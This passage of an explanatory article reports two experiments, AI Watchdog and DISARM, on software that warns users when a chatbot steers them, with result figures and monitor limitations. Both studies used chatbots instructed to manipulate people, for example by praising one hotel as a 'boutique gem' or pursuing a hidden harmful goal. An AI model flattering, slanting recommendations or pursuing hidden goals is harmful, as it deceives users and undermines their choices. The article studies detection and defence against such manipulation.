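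Nobody has tested whether less concentrated markets produce less manipulative assistants. The argument for breaking up companies rests more on how much harm a dominant assistant could do if its owner chose to slant its answers, which is a reason to act before there is evidence of harm.

### Software on the user's side

Software may be able to warn people when an assistant is steering them, without waiting for legislation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that appears beside the chat window. After each reply, a separate model checks the exchange for five behaviours, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human experiences. If it detects one, the dog barks and a message prompts the user to think again.

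The researchers tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them at ten fixed points. At one of these, it called one hotel a "boutique gem" and described a cheaper, better-rated hotel in a single plain sentence. Some participants had no help. Others read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one version of the briefing included a writing exercise. The rest saw warnings during the conversation. Half of them could dismiss the warnings, and the other half had to write a reply before continuing.

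| | Steered recommendations that people followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning, reply required | 63.0% |
| Live warning, dismissable | 53.7% |

Only the dismissable warning was clearly better than no help. It cut the share by 18 percentage points, though with 30 people in each group the true reduction could be from about 8 to 28. Half the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings. Neither the briefings nor having to write a reply clearly helped, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from either.

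Participants could also flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted attempts. The dismissable warning changed what people did without making them report more manipulation. Perhaps it made them pause at the right moment, or perhaps they followed the warning as readily as they had followed the chatbot.

In the group with dismissable warnings, the Watchdog also raised about four alarms per person at points where the script contained no manipulation, and it missed about one scripted attempt in eight. Frequent false alarms might put people off good advice, but the experiment can't show whether they did because it measured compliance only with steered recommendations. The decisions were also hypothetical, so participants didn't have to pay for the hotels they chose.

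A larger experiment had an even stronger result under easier conditions. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM named the tactic in each manipulative message and the goal it might serve. People who had DISARM moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those without it, a reduction of 78%.

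DISARM could read the chatbot's own plan for each reply, so it didn't have to detect the tactics. When the researchers tried to identify them from the text alone, their classifier agreed with the plan only slightly more often than chance. No company would willingly give a customer's software that kind of access. A law could require operators to share at least their system prompts with such tools, giving them some of the information they would otherwise have to guess. Published prompts would be more useful if software could read them, since few shoppers would.

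Users would not always defend themselves even if they had perfect information. People using DISARM continued the conversation without resisting in about 40% of their messages, and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry that warnings might make people feel safe enough to stay in a conversation they should leave. They think an interface should sometimes tell people to stop using the assistant altogether.

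Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that a monitor also persuades people. It comments on another system's advice while someone is deciding, and in their experiment it changed people's choices without making them more aware of manipulation. A company could use the same design to warn customers away from a competitor's honest recommendations. A monitor also reads every message, so it could be used to identify who is easiest to steer. In the experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative advice and noticed less of the manipulation. The researchers therefore want outsiders to audit both the monitor and the assistant, and the monitor to run on the user's own device. Their prototype still sends each exchange to a model they host.
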